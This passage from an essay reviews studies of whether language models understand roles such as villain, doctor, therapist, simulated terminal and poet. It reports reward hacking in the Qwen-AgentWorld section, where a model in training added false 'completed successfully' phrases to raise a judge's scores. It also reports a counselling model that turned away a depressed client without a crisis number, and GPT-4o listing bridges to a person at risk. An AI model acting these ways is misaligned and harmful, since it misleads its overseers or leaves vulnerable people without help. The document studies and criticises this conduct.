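A model may also fail to play people who are unlike the default assistant. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to be Bad*, had 18 models play 800 fictional characters, with 200 at each of four moral levels. Jean Valjean, the reformed convict in *Les Misérables*, was a moral paragon, and Joffrey Baratheon, the cruel boy king of *Game of Thrones*, was a villain. Language models marked the performances and deducted between 1 and 5 points for each departure from the character's traits. The score was

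$$5 - 0.5D - 0.1D_m + 0.15T,$$

where $D$ is the total deducted, $D_m$ the largest single deduction and $T$ the number of turns the character spoke.

Paragons averaged 3.21, flawed but good characters 3.14, egoists 2.71 and villains 2.62. The largest drop came when the characters became selfish, before they became malicious. The difference between paragons and villains is 0.59, equivalent to a little over one extra point of deductions if nothing else changed, or about one more minor lapse per character. Language models judged these lapses, and PersonaEval gives some reason to distrust them as judges of character.

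When Claude Opus 4.1 played two scheming fantasy rulers, it had them abandon their schemes and shout insults and threats at each other. Yi and colleagues believe that safety training makes models avoid deceit more than open aggression, but they inferred this cause without testing any model before its safety training. They single out the Claude models as strongly trained for safety, yet Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3 had lower villain scores than any of them. A more mundane explanation is that manipulation is hard to write. To write a manipulative queen, a model has to keep track of what her victim believes and wants, which it doesn't need to do if she only shouts insults.

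A model playing an ignorant character must hold back things it could easily say. In *Role-Playing Evaluation for Large Language Models*, El Boudouri, Nuninger and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4o to play Ilya Petrov, a monk in a remote Russian monastery in the year 1125. When another character asked him who directed the film *Inception*, the monk replied that this concerned events far beyond his time, and then named Christopher Nolan. GPT-4o kept modern or otherwise inappropriate knowledge out of its replies in 5.8% of such cases, compared with 59.8% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may well do better.

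Llama 3.2 1B, a tiny model, scored 48.1%, far above GPT-4o. This may be partly because the experimenters checked for forbidden knowledge by searching replies for key words, so a model could pass because it didn't know the answer itself. A model playing a monk in 1125 would also pass if it said that he couldn't remember who directed the film, although the word "film" should puzzle him. To play him well, a model has to work out which questions would make sense to him, which takes more understanding than leaving out a name.

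Models let knowledge slip in much the same way when they played Luz de Araujo and colleagues' unschooled characters and Sturgeon and colleagues' Darwin.

### Inability and reluctance

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished a speaker's competence, which is what she knows of her language, from her performance, which is what she does with it on a particular occasion. A tired speaker may garble a sentence she can normally say easily. Chomsky's distinction resembles Block's between a capacity and a disposition, and it matters here because post-training changes what models are disposed to do. A model that plays a villain badly may lack the competence to write a convincing lie, or may have learned in training to avoid writing one.

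To tell reluctance from inability, a tester can test the same skill in a scene that removes the reason for reluctance. The scheming queen could deceive a kidnapper to free a child. If the model now writes a subtle deception, reluctance probably explains the shouting. If the queen still shouts, the model probably can't do much better. The tester could also ask the model, as an editor, which of two speeches is more manipulative. A model that picks the right speech knows something about manipulation, though it might still be unable to write one well. The most direct test would compare the same model before and after its safety training, although a model that hasn't yet learned to follow instructions may perform badly for other reasons.

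Zhang and colleagues found that when a profile called for bad behaviour, characters played by five of the six models behaved badly about four times in five. This counts against a general inability to portray bad behaviour. Reluctance can't apply to all bad behaviour either, and Yi and colleagues may be right that it depends on the kind.

GPT-4o's error in playing the monk is easier to diagnose. The monk's remark about events far beyond his time suggests that the model detected the anachronism and answered anyway, probably because post-training rewards answering questions. A tester could add to the instruction that the monk knows of nothing that happened after 1125. If the model then stopped naming film directors, it already had the competence and had only misinterpreted the request.

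Reluctance can't explain most potemkins, because no developer trains a model to avoid rhymes. Some could still be failures of performance. A model that writes a poem one word at a time, with no chance to revise, may end a line on a word that has no good rhyme. Letting it correct a draft would show whether that was the problem.

Hidden competence can also become an excuse, because anyone can say after any failure that the model had the ability but didn't show it. The claim is worth taking seriously only if someone can name conditions under which the model succeeds and then show that it does. Even then, the competence may not help a person who depends on the model to perform the role.

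### Which failures count against understanding

The total number of errors is weak evidence of whether a model understands a role. Suppose two models each handle 100 prescriptions as a pharmacist and get 90 right. In ten of the cases, the patient's history changes the answer, as it does for the man with cancer. One model makes ten scattered slips, such as misreading a figure or skipping a line, and gets most of those cases right on a second attempt. The other gets exactly the ten cases where history matters wrong every time, although it can explain why a patient's history is important. The first model's mistakes make it less reliable, and a hospital might reject it for that reason alone. Only the second model's mistakes are strong evidence against understanding, because its explanation doesn't affect its decisions in the cases where it should.

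A consistent mistake with a simple source is less serious. If a model has the wrong maximum dose for one drug but applies it sensibly to every patient, it is like a person who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables. The model is wrong about a fact but can still understand what the maximum is for.

If a model refuses to play a poisoner or does so half-heartedly, that is no evidence that it doesn't understand poisoners, provided it can do the same things for a harmless purpose. When a model reveals knowledge its character shouldn't have, the mistake has to be judged by whether it persists. A model playing a monk spoils the game if it shows that it knows about cinema. But if a model playing a pharmacist has been told plainly that a husband doesn't know about his wife's prescription, and it mentions the prescription to him, it has failed to keep track of what another person knows.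 Doing so repeatedly counts against the fourth ability.

A tester can learn more by asking the model to judge its own answer. After the model has refused the man with cancer, she can remove the names from the exchange, open a new conversation and ask whether the pharmacist acted correctly. If the model identifies the refusal as a mistake, a hospital could add a second check before any answer reaches a patient, but a check by the same model won't protect the man if the model approves of the refusal.

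## The doctor's role as a test of knowledge, consultation and duty

To become board certified, an American psychiatrist must pass a written examination and interview patients while examiners watch, as Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) note in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses*. A licensing board can still stop her from practising if she mistreats someone. Researchers have put language models through rough equivalents of these checks, so medicine provides separate evidence on the five abilities that make up understanding a role. Much of this evidence comes from models that are now a year or two old.

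### Examination questions with the right answer removed

Language models have little room to improve on ordinary medical examinations. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* tested four models from 2025 on 793 questions from Japan's national medical examination. Their scores ranged from 95.6% for Grok-4 to 97.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But some of the questions dated from 2019, so the models' training data may have included them.

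Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried to separate recall from reasoning. They took 100 questions from MedQA, a standard multiple-choice set, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", leaving the patient's details unchanged. In one question the correct option had been "Reassurance", so a candidate who saw that the patient needed nothing more should now have rejected all the other options. A clinician checked whether the new option was correct in each question, and 68 questions remained.

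All six models scored lower on the altered questions. The two that reason at length before answering fell least, DeepSeek-R1 from 93% to 84% and OpenAI's o3-mini from 96% to 79%. The other four fell by 26 to 38 percentage points, and the weakest, Llama 3.3 70B, went from 81% to 43%.

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasoned through the questions would have scored the same on both versions. That seems too strict, because the altered questions are probably harder for anyone. On the original, a candidate only has to see that one option is better than the rest. On the altered version, she has to be confident that every remaining option is wrong. Suppose there are four of them and she correctly rejects each one 95% of the time. If her errors are independent, her chance of rejecting all four is

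$$0.95^4 \approx 0.81.$$

o3-mini's score of 79% is close to that. To score 43% in this way, a candidate would have to accept each wrong option almost one time in five, which is a serious weakness in anything that gives medical advice. Bedi and colleagues did not give the questions to doctors, so the study can't show how far a good doctor's score would fall.

A model may also have learned that "none of the other answers" is rarely correct on exams, a pattern unrelated to medicine. A tester could check this by removing the options and asking what the patient needs. If the model then recommended reassurance, it had the knowledge, and the list of options caused its mistake.

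Being misled by a list of options matters outside examinations, though. The parent of the feverish seven-week-old might ask whether to give him paracetamol or ibuprofen, and the right answer is neither. A model that tends to pick the best of the options it is given will give her the wrong answer, however well it has learned the guidelines.

The drop is therefore good evidence that these models' scores overstated how well they could apply what they had learned, but weak evidence that they did no reasoning. The two reasoning models' scores fell least, so newer models may well do better. However, *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026) still starts from the view that models handle board questions much better than complex medical reasoning.

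### Consultations with actors and with patients

In a consultation, the doctor has to find the relevant facts herself, and medical schools test this with an objective structured clinical examination. The candidate interviews actors who have each learned a case, and examiners mark her history-taking, reasoning and communication.

Google built the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer, or AMIE, for this kind of conversation. In *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024), actors played patients in 149 cases from Canada, Britain and India, and consulted both AMIE and a primary care physician by text chat, in random order. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes AMIE's performance in such simulations as comparable to the physicians' and in some respects better. The physicians were not used to consulting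 by text chat, which may have lowered their scores.

Later simulations were harder. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* compared AMIE with 21 physicians on 100 multi-visit cases, and specialists judged its management reasoning to be no worse than the physicians'. Palepu and Schaekermann (2026), in *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations*, describe a version that consults by video, where a doctor can notice how a patient walks or breathes. Google reports that clinical evaluators rated it favourably in a randomised study that again used actors.

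Patients often don't know which facts about their case matter, whereas an actor playing a patient does and will usually give them to anyone who asks the right question. Brodeur and colleagues therefore had 100 patients at a Boston clinic chat with AMIE shortly before an urgent care appointment, between April and November 2025. AMIE took a history, summarised it so that the patient could correct it, and suggested diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. The researchers had to exclude two further conversations in which the patient wanted to discuss something other than the complaint in the clinic's records, a complication that cases written for actors seldom include.

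AMIE's first seven suggestions included the final diagnosis for 88 of the 98 patients who kept their appointments, and its top suggestion was right for 55. Evaluators compared its diagnoses and treatment plans with those of the clinic's doctors, without knowing which were which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but they rated the doctors' plans as more practical and more cost-effective. A doctor who works in a clinic knows how long a scan takes to arrange and which patients will come back for one. This resembles the local knowledge that Collins lost when he stopped visiting the physicists, and a model that has only one patient's messages to go on has little chance to learn it.

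Flaws in the comparison could favour either side. The doctors could examine the patient, which AMIE could not. But most of the doctors who returned the survey had read AMIE's conversation and list of diagnoses first, so their answers were not independent of AMIE's. No test confirmed the final diagnosis for 52 of the 98 patients, and in those cases a doctor influenced by AMIE's list could have raised AMIE's score by agreeing with it. This is less worrying because AMIE was still fairly accurate for the 46 patients whose diagnosis a test confirmed. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* announces a trial with Included Health, an American provider, that should allow a fairer comparison.

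### Where the exchange goes wrong

Most people who ask a chatbot about their health use a general-purpose one without a doctor's supervision. Bean and colleagues studied this situation in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, a randomised experiment with 1,298 people in Britain, first released in 2025. Participants read medical scenarios written by doctors, then said what might be wrong and what kind of care they would seek. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all from 2024, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

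When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People who consulted the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%, which was no better than the control group.

Participants often left out facts that the scenario had given them, and the models often didn't ask for them. In many conversations, the models mentioned relevant conditions but the participant went on to name something else, partly because a reply might list several possibilities without making clear which one mattered.

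A large part of a doctor's job is getting the facts out of someone who doesn't know which facts matter, so the first of these losses shouldn't simply be blamed on the participants. If a parent writes only that her son is hot and won't settle, a doctor asks how old he is. A model that waits for her to mention his age fails to account for the possibility that she doesn't know it matters. Preventing the second loss is also part of the job, because a consultation isn't finished if the doctor names the right illness fourth in a list and lets the patient leave thinking it is the first one.

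But the models in Bean's study were not instructed to take a history, so they may have been able to take one even though they didn't. *SymptomAI* (Breda and Sunshine, 2026), a much larger experiment, supports this reading. In it, 13,917 people discussed their own symptoms with one of five versions of a system built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, already an old model. In one version the user led the conversation, as with an ordinary chatbot. Two versions asked standard questions taught in medical schools, and two generated their own questions. All four questioning versions were significantly more likely than the user-led one to include the diagnosis that the participant later reported receiving from a healthcare provider.

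The same study compared the system with clinicians who read the conversations and wrote their own lists of diagnoses. Clinicians ranked the system's list best in 53% of cases. This is limited evidence of the system's skill because the clinicians writing lists could not ask their own questions, and Breda and Sunshine acknowledge that these clinicians might have sought different information.

Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, also changed only the instructions. They randomly assigned people preparing for a doctor's appointment to one of two chatbots running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, one with minimal instructions and one that followed a set procedure. The structured chatbot gathered information about the patient's circumstances, explained what the visit might involve, answered questions and helped the patient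 choose what to raise. Clinicians reviewed completed conversations and judged the preparation comprehensive in 67% of those with the structured chatbot and 51% of those with the other. Among participants who answered a survey, 74% felt prepared after using the structured chatbot, compared with 57% after using the other.

Earlier studies of role instructions found that telling a model it is an expert added little. Explaining what a good consultation consists of evidently adds more, but the developers are then supplying part of the understanding, much as the experimenters did when they told GPT-4.5 how to pass for a person. Gemini could ask sensible questions and use the answers once somebody had decided that it should ask, whereas a doctor who understands her role makes that decision herself.

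Tan and colleagues also found no significant correlation between patients' and clinicians' ratings of the conversations. A patient who feels well prepared after a chat therefore has little evidence that the preparation was good.

### Language models as therapists and counsellors

A clinician can know the medicine, conduct the interview well and still wrong her patient. Moore and colleagues studied this possibility in therapy. They reviewed ten professional documents and drew out rules such as not stigmatising clients and not going along with delusions. They included these rules in the instructions for GPT-4o and several versions of Llama, so the experiments tested whether the models would apply duties stated in their instructions.

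In the first experiment, each model read descriptions of people with depression, schizophrenia, alcohol dependence or only everyday troubles, and answered questions from an American survey on stigma. One question was whether the model would be willing to work closely with the person. GPT-4o gave stigmatising answers 38% of the time and Llama 3.1 405B 75% of the time. Neither did so for people with everyday troubles. Another question was about letting the person marry into the family. The models have no family, and they may have been reproducing what the public would answer. Moore and colleagues accept that survey answers may not predict how a model treats a client.

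In the second, more informative experiment, a psychiatrist on the team helped write ten messages that a client might send, two for each of five symptoms. The researchers also inserted these messages into transcripts of real therapy sessions. Every model replied inappropriately at least a fifth of the time, while sixteen human therapists responded appropriately 93% of the time. The models almost always handled mania well, but the two largest responded appropriately to delusions only about 45% of the time. When a client said that he knew he was dead, every model asked him to say more and none told him that he was alive.

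In another message, someone who had just lost a job asked about tall bridges in New York. GPT-4o expressed sympathy, suggested contacting a mental health professional, and then named some bridges. The suggestion shows that the model recognised the danger, but it named the bridges anyway. A therapist who recognised the danger would have changed the whole reply. The engineering models that noticed a problem was impossible and still produced figures for it made the same kind of mistake as GPT-4o.

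*How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports an 18-month study of seven trained peer counsellors. The counsellors wrote instructions telling models to use cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people re-examine unhelpful thoughts. They tried the instructions on themselves in 110 sessions. Three licensed psychologists then assessed 27 simulated sessions. The researchers sorted the problems they found into 15 types and compared them with professional codes.

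Some of the problems concern technique. The models kept classifying different thoughts as "black-and-white thinking", and held up personal independence as an ideal to a client worried about her place in her family. Others concern safety. When a client wrote that the day had left them lonely and depressed, one model replied that it was unable to help and recommended talking to a professional or someone they trusted, but gave no crisis number. A psychologist observed that the client had been describing rejection, and that the model had rejected them again. The fifth ability requires more than recognising a limit, because a counsellor who steps out of the role still has to leave the client with someone who can help.

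These findings show what can go wrong, but not how often. The counsellors were looking for faults, and the 15 types cover only the models' faults, not those of the human counsellors who led the real sessions behind the simulations. The models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3, all now outdated. Iftikhar and colleagues also count phrases such as "I understand" as deceptive empathy, because a model has no self that could understand. A model could avoid this violation only by dropping the phrases, so the violation is little evidence about whether the model understands the duty not to mislead a client.

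More favourable evidence comes from a randomised trial by Heinz and colleagues, described by Moore and colleagues. It tested Therabot, a model that the researchers had further trained on therapy dialogues they selected. Over four weeks, Therabot reduced several common mental health symptoms more than being on a waiting list did. The trial excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis, a second model monitored for crises, and clinicians reviewed every message to correct mistakes. These precautions were sensible, but they meant that people and other software performed some of the therapist's most important duties. The trial is good evidence that such a system can help people, but it provides little evidence about whether the system would stop when it should.

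### Whether a system that cannot be struck off can grasp a duty

In a statement quoted by IFLScience, Iftikhar says that governing boards and malpractice law hold human therapists to account, but that no established framework does the same for language models that act as counsellors. Her complaint is about regulation, but it also suggests a reason to doubt that a model can understand a doctor's duties. A doctor who fails a patient may face a lawsuit, lose her licence and feel ashamed, and none of this can happen to a language model. If a duty is something a person answers for, a system that never answers for anything can recite duties but cannot understand them.

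The reply is that knowing what a duty requires differs from being bound by it. A lay member of a disciplinary panel can judge whether a doctor should have referred a patient, although she is not a registered doctor herself. A retired surgeon still understands consent, although she no longer has patients to obtain it from. A newly qualified doctor, by contrast, may have duties that she does not yet understand.

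A defender of the objection could answer that the panel member and the surgeon have both taken the blame for something in their lives, and a model never has. People often learn the limits of a duty by overstepping them and facing someone they have hurt. This objection is better because, like Stephen Turner's argument about the daughter who doesn't know what love is, it predicts unreliable judgments in new cases, and the therapist studies found such judgments.

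But a model is equally unaccountable in every conversation, so its lack of accountability can't explain why the same models handled mania almost perfectly and delusions badly, or why they did much better when Moore and colleagues put the professional rules into the instruction. Uneven training explains both more easily. If a later model handled delusions as well as the human therapists did, it would still have no licence to lose, but it would be hard to say what part of the duty it didn't understand.

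Shame and the fear of a lawsuit matter for trust because they give a doctor a reason to do her duty when nobody is watching. But they are a poor guide to whether she understands that duty. A doctor who is afraid of being sued may order a scan that her patient doesn't need, and her fear doesn't improve her understanding of her duty.

The reply is incomplete because some duties depend on who holds them. Moore and colleagues mention that American therapists have a duty to warn or protect anyone a client credibly threatens, and they find it unclear what a model should do in that position. A model could state the duty correctly and apply it to an imaginary therapist, but in a live conversation it may be unable to reach the person in danger. The relevant knowledge is then that someone else must act, and how to involve them. Whether anyone is available depends on the company or hospital that runs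 the service, and a court can hold either responsible.

Moore and colleagues also argue that the bond between therapist and client requires someone with an identity and a stake in the relationship. If they are right, a model cannot perform one of a therapist's central tasks, even if it understands every duty on the list.

### What the record supports for each ability

The evidence is strongest for performing a doctor's tasks, as long as those tasks consist of asking, reasoning and writing. Brodeur and colleagues interviewed the clinic's doctors and the physicians who supervised the chats. The clinic's doctors compared AMIE's notes to a third-year medical student's, while the supervising physicians placed AMIE nearer to a resident. Those levels are years of training apart, but people at both do useful work under supervision. The favourable results on physical signs still come from actors on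 video.

None of these experiments directly tested whether a model understands a doctor's purpose. The structured chatbot's better preparation doesn't show that it does, because the developers had worked out what patients need before an appointment and written it into the instruction. GPT-4o's reply about the bridges suggests that it lacks a firm grasp of a therapist's purpose, since a therapist's first concern in that situation is to keep the client alive.

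The evidence on how models handle new cases is mixed and mostly out of date. In both the altered examination questions and the counselling sessions, models applied a familiar answer where it didn't fit. The reasoning models did this much less. The examination study could be repeated cheaply with models from 2026, and with doctors for comparison.

Models can respond to another person's position when instructed to find out what it is, but they have been less reliable at noticing the need to do so without being told. Patients who used AMIE often said that it made them feel understood. This is weak evidence that it did understand them, because patients' and clinicians' ratings did not match in the study by Tan and colleagues.

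The evidence is weakest on whether AMIE knows when to stop. No supervisor had to halt any of its 100 conversations, but clinic staff had already screened out emergencies, and a physician watched every exchange. Supervisors spoke up three times, once to make clearer when the patient should seek emergency care. AMIE's uncertainty about the diagnosis shrank by a similar amount during a conversation whether or not its final list of diagnoses was right, so its growing confidence would be a poor guide to when to call a doctor. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of published studies, found that chatbots did not consistently give appropriate guidance in emergencies. A good test would start with a routine complaint, such as a sore shoulder, and have the patient mention chest pain halfway through, while answering a question about something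 else.

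## The engine, the artist and the voice as further tests

A doctor's mistake can take weeks to come to light, and mistakes are much easier to find in some roles and much harder in others. When a model acts as a command terminal, a tester can compare its output with what a real terminal would print. When it writes as a poet, its work may delight one good critic and bore another, and nobody has the authority to say which critic is wrong. When it speaks for night-shift nurses, it can be right or wrong about them, but the nurses are seldom there to correct it.

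These differences allow a rough test of the view that models have only adaptability of form. If that view were correct, we would expect models to do badly as terminals and well as poets with casual readers. We would also expect them to seem to speak well for the nurses until someone checks with the nurses themselves.

### Whether acting as a machine is a social role

*Engine* here means a machine or fixed procedure that a model imitates, such as a command terminal, an interpreter (software that runs a program's instructions), a chess engine or the software behind a text game. None of these seems to be a social role. A terminal has no position among people and no obligations to them. If a student types the command that deletes her thesis, a terminal deletes it, and it would be malfunctioning if it asked about her wellbeing instead.

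Before electronic computers, though, people did similar work for a living and were called computers. They also had duties beyond the arithmetic, such as telling the astronomer who employed them that one of his figures looked wrong. A model that acts as a terminal carries out the procedure but doesn't take on such duties.

Acting as an engine therefore tests only two of the five abilities, performing tasks and applying rules to new cases. It tests them well because a sympathetic or professional manner doesn't help the model succeed. It also tests whether the model can keep track of changes, which social roles require too. A model playing a pharmacist must track who knows about a prescription, much as a model playing a terminal must track where a file is.

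### One wrong file listing

In December 2022, shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Jonas Degrave told it to act as a Linux terminal, a program that accepts typed commands and prints the results. Hackaday's *A VM in an AI* (2022) recounts that he listed the files and created a new, readable text file. He then ran small programs. Willison (2022), a software developer who linked to the demonstration that week, noted that by the end ChatGPT was inventing replies from imaginary versions of itself.

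ChatGPT was predicting the output of a Linux machine that did not exist. It gave the first ten prime numbers correctly, but that is weak evidence that it could work through a program, because those numbers appear together in many texts. The file is slightly better evidence because its contents came from the session, but the model only had to repeat text from a few lines earlier to show them again.

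A short session can ask for more than repetition. Suppose someone starts in an empty directory (a folder) and types these commands.

| Command | What it does | What a real terminal prints |
|---|---|---|
| `echo "10 mg" > dose.txt` | Creates a file containing "10 mg" | Nothing |
| `cp dose.txt old.txt` | Copies the file | Nothing |
| `echo "100 mg" > dose.txt` | Replaces the text in the original | Nothing |
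| `mkdir sent` | Creates a directory called "sent" | Nothing |
| `mv dose.txt sent` | Moves the original into that directory | Nothing |
| `ls` | Lists what is in the current directory | `old.txt  sent` |
| `cat old.txt` | Shows the contents of the copy | `10 mg` |

The first five commands print nothing, so a model can imitate the terminal perfectly up to that point without keeping track of anything. The listing is the first output that depends on what happened to the files. A model that had learned only what listings look like might well print `dose.txt  old.txt  sent`, which has the right layout and lists names from the session in alphabetical order, but doesn't apply the move.

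A lenient marking scheme could miss this. The wrong listing contains everything in the right one plus one extra name, so it would score well on word overlap. *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) makes the general point that a good score on such measures doesn't guarantee that a user of the simulation would make the same decision as a user of the real thing. Here, someone who trusted the wrong listing would think she still had to send the file.

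The next command helps to show what kind of mistake it was. If the user types `cat dose.txt`, a real terminal returns an error because no such file exists. A model that gives this error after listing the file has probably made a slip. One that prints "100 mg" is consistent with its own listing, so it seems to have a settled but mistaken record of where the file is. A correct listing after five commands is only modest evidence that a model tracks the state, but the tester can easily add fifty more commands.

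### Better at errors than at files

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, Alibaba, 2026) compared simulated terminals, phones, websites and other software with real ones. The comparison had to allow for terminal output that has no single right answer. The contents of a file that the user wrote earlier must match exactly, but the time of day and the version number of preinstalled software only have to be plausible, because the model has no way to determine them.

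The best model overall, which the Qwen Team had trained for this purpose, scored 58.7 out of 100 when another model graded its output against the real output. In automatic checks of particular skills, GPT-5.4 correctly reproduced a terminal's errors, such as the message that appears when someone tries to delete a file that doesn't exist, in 88.7% of cases. But when the right output depended on an earlier change, no model scored above 56.1%. A model can learn what error messages look like from other terminal sessions, but it has to work out where a particular file is from the current session.

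The models also learned the right format sooner than they learned to stay consistent with earlier events. When the Qwen Team trained its smaller model, format scores made 90% of their total improvement within about 90 training steps, while consistency scores took about 250. Consistency improved more in the end, so the model wasn't only learning to produce output that looked right. In one session, it had to give the size of a file whose contents had appeared several turns earlier. It counted the characters one at a time, including the line breaks, and correctly arrived at 53.

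An exact standard helps only if somebody applies it. During training, the model began to add phrases claiming that an operation had completed successfully, because they raised the judge model's scores. The Qwen Team reduced the problem partly by adding automated checks that these phrases didn't affect.

### Running a program without a computer

Text games are a harder test because things the player never touched can also change. In *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 a full description of a game's objects, the rules and a player's action, and asked it to describe the objects after the action. In one case, a player turns on a sink with a cup in it, and the cup fills with water even though the player acted only on the sink.

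When something in the game should have changed, GPT-4 got the whole result right at most 59.9% of the time. It did much better on direct effects, with a best score of 77.1%, than on the knock-on effects, where its best was 49.7%. It had most trouble with properties that required arithmetic or common sense, such as the temperature of bath water. The errors also add up. If the chance of success is the same at each step and the steps are independent, the chance of getting ten in a row right is

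$$0.599^{10} \approx 0.006.$$

Four of the researchers tried five games on which GPT-4 did poorly. They got 80% right, so the task was fair, though having designed it gave them an advantage.

Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, tested models much newer than GPT-4 on 400 cases in Python and C++. The models had to work out what each program would print, without running it. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of them, was right 93.0% of the time for inputs that needed a shorter run and 77.0% for inputs that needed a longer one. It was right less often about the values the program was storing at a particular moment, scoring 65.5% partway through a loop and 63.5% just after the loop ended.

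These scores depended heavily on the model reasoning before it answered. With reasoning set to its minimum, it got 46.2% on the shorter runs and under 8% partway through the loop. The model seems able to work out what a program does when it can write down the intermediate steps, much as a person would on paper.

The drop on longer runs is weaker evidence against understanding than it looks. One of the programs reads a string of zeros and ones and updates a few running totals at every character. The shorter input has five characters and the longer one has 1,002. A programmer who understood every line would probably slip somewhere working through all 1,002 by hand. Longer inputs can also make a program take different paths through its code, as Chen, Bucur and colleagues acknowledge. A student who was right 93% of the time would clearly understand a good deal about programs, even though an interpreter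 with that accuracy would be useless.

Inconsistency across small changes is more worrying. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) took short programs from a published test and gave each one ten new inputs. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored about 99% on the published inputs. On the new ones, Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 99%, but GPT-5.2 fell to 80% and got every new input right for only 56% of the programs. Spiess and colleagues ran both models at their default settings, so GPT-5.2 may have reasoned less. That could explain its 80% on the new inputs, but not its 99% on the published ones. The gap suggests that it had seen the published questions, or very similar ones, in training.

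Some of the new inputs made the programs crash. Stopping with an error is part of an interpreter's job, just as refusing a prescription is part of a pharmacist's. GPT-5.2 predicted the right error in 15% of these cases and Gemini 3 Pro in 49%, while GPT-5 Nano, a smaller model, did so in 72%. Spiess and colleagues suspect that models trained to follow instructions supplied a believable value because the instructions asked for the program's output. Models have made the same mistake with impossible engineering problems.

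A tester can also change the rules of the language. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) gave openly available coding models a formal definition of each instruction, sometimes with the usual keywords changed. The models' accuracy dropped sharply, and they fell back on patterns from training. A chess player would also make mistakes if the bishop and the knight swapped moves, but she could check the new rules before each turn.

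### Keeping a world or a chessboard in order

A model can get the final state of a scene right but its causes wrong. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *World Agent*, had eight models run simulated worlds by turning each part of a story into changes in an explicit record. In one scene, a courier carries a card to a gate, and a guard uses the card to open it. A model might record that both people arrived and that the gate opened, but leave out the courier handing over the card. In the hardest version, where the models had to build everything except the map themselves, all eight scored lowest on whether events had the right causes. Their average on that measure fell from 0.68 in the easiest version to 0.36, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

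In another part of the study, the models had to predict how a world would develop on its own. Five of the eight scored between 0.56 and 0.72 when given explicit rules, but none scored above 0.15 when given only a general description. Chen, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models rely on the text of the rules and have not really mastered how the world works. That conclusion is too harsh, because nobody can predict an exact number from a description that leaves it out. The models were considerably better at predicting which rules would apply, which is about as much as a person could do with the same description.

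Chess is a cleaner case because a list of moves determines exactly where every piece stands (*Chess-World-Model*, 2026). In *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), leading models from February 2026 played one another without a list of legal moves. Nearly all the models favoured the Sicilian Defence, and they were roughly equal in the early stages. Later the weaker ones fell behind and attempted more illegal moves. One would expect this of a player who has memorised openings, because the early positions appear in thousands of books and the later ones may never have occurred before.

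The rankings also changed from game to game. Gemini 3 Pro was the best at chess and Werewolf, a party game of deception, but lost money at poker, where GPT-5.2 did best. Success in several of these games is therefore better evidence of understanding than success in as many roles that all reward an agreeable manner.

The engine results count against the view that models have only adaptability of form, because a system with nothing else could not correctly predict the output of unfamiliar programs more than 90% of the time. But the models fail on long runs, altered rules and changes mentioned only once, which is where a mixture of recall, form and partial understanding would fail.

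### Poems that casual readers prefer

An artist makes works such as poems, stories or songs for other people. Critics disagree about what makes a work good, and sometimes about what art is for. This makes it hard to test whether a model understands the role's purpose.

In *AI-Generated Poetry Is Indistinguishable from Human-Written Poetry and Is Rated More Favorably* (2024), Porter and Machery gave 1,634 people ten poems each. Five were by a well-known poet, such as Emily Dickinson or T. S. Eliot, and ChatGPT had written the other five in that poet's style. The readers correctly told human poems from machine poems 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. In a second experiment, other readers rated the machine's poems higher on most qualities, including beauty and rhythm. But they rated poems lower when told a machine had written them.

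The model was GPT-3.5, which was far from the best even in 2024. Porter and Machery suggest that its poems did better because they were easier to follow, and that people mistook the difficulty of the real poems for a machine's incoherence. About nine in ten of the readers read poetry a few times a year at most, which put them in the same position as the social scientists who gave Collins and the physicists similar marks. Their preference for its poems is very weak evidence that GPT-3.5 understood what Eliot was doing when he wrote difficult ones. A system that reproduces genres, as Gershon describes ChatGPT, would do well in this experiment.

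The obvious remedy is to ask experts, as Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) did in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, using imitations of 50 award-winning authors. Graduate-trained writers and several leading models each produced passages of up to 450 words, and expert and lay readers compared them without knowing who had written which. When the models worked from instructions and examples, the experts strongly preferred the human imitations for closeness to the author's style and for quality, but lay readers had no such clear preference.

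Chakrabarty and colleagues then trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, and the experts switched to preferring the machine's writing. The odds ratio, where 1 means no preference and anything higher means a preference for the machine, rose from 0.16 to 8.16 for style and from 0.13 to 1.87 for quality. The extra training had removed many of the clichés and other habits that people use to recognise machine prose.

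So expert judgement, which exposed the astronomers who tried to pass as gravitational-wave physicists, no longer favours the human here. The model may have come to understand the authors, but a simpler explanation is that 450 words are too few to require understanding. In the stylometric study described earlier, function words alone were enough to identify an author, so a good deal of style can evidently be captured without grasping what the author is saying. A novelist's understanding shows more in what she leaves out over 300 pages, or in how she would treat a subject she never wrote about.

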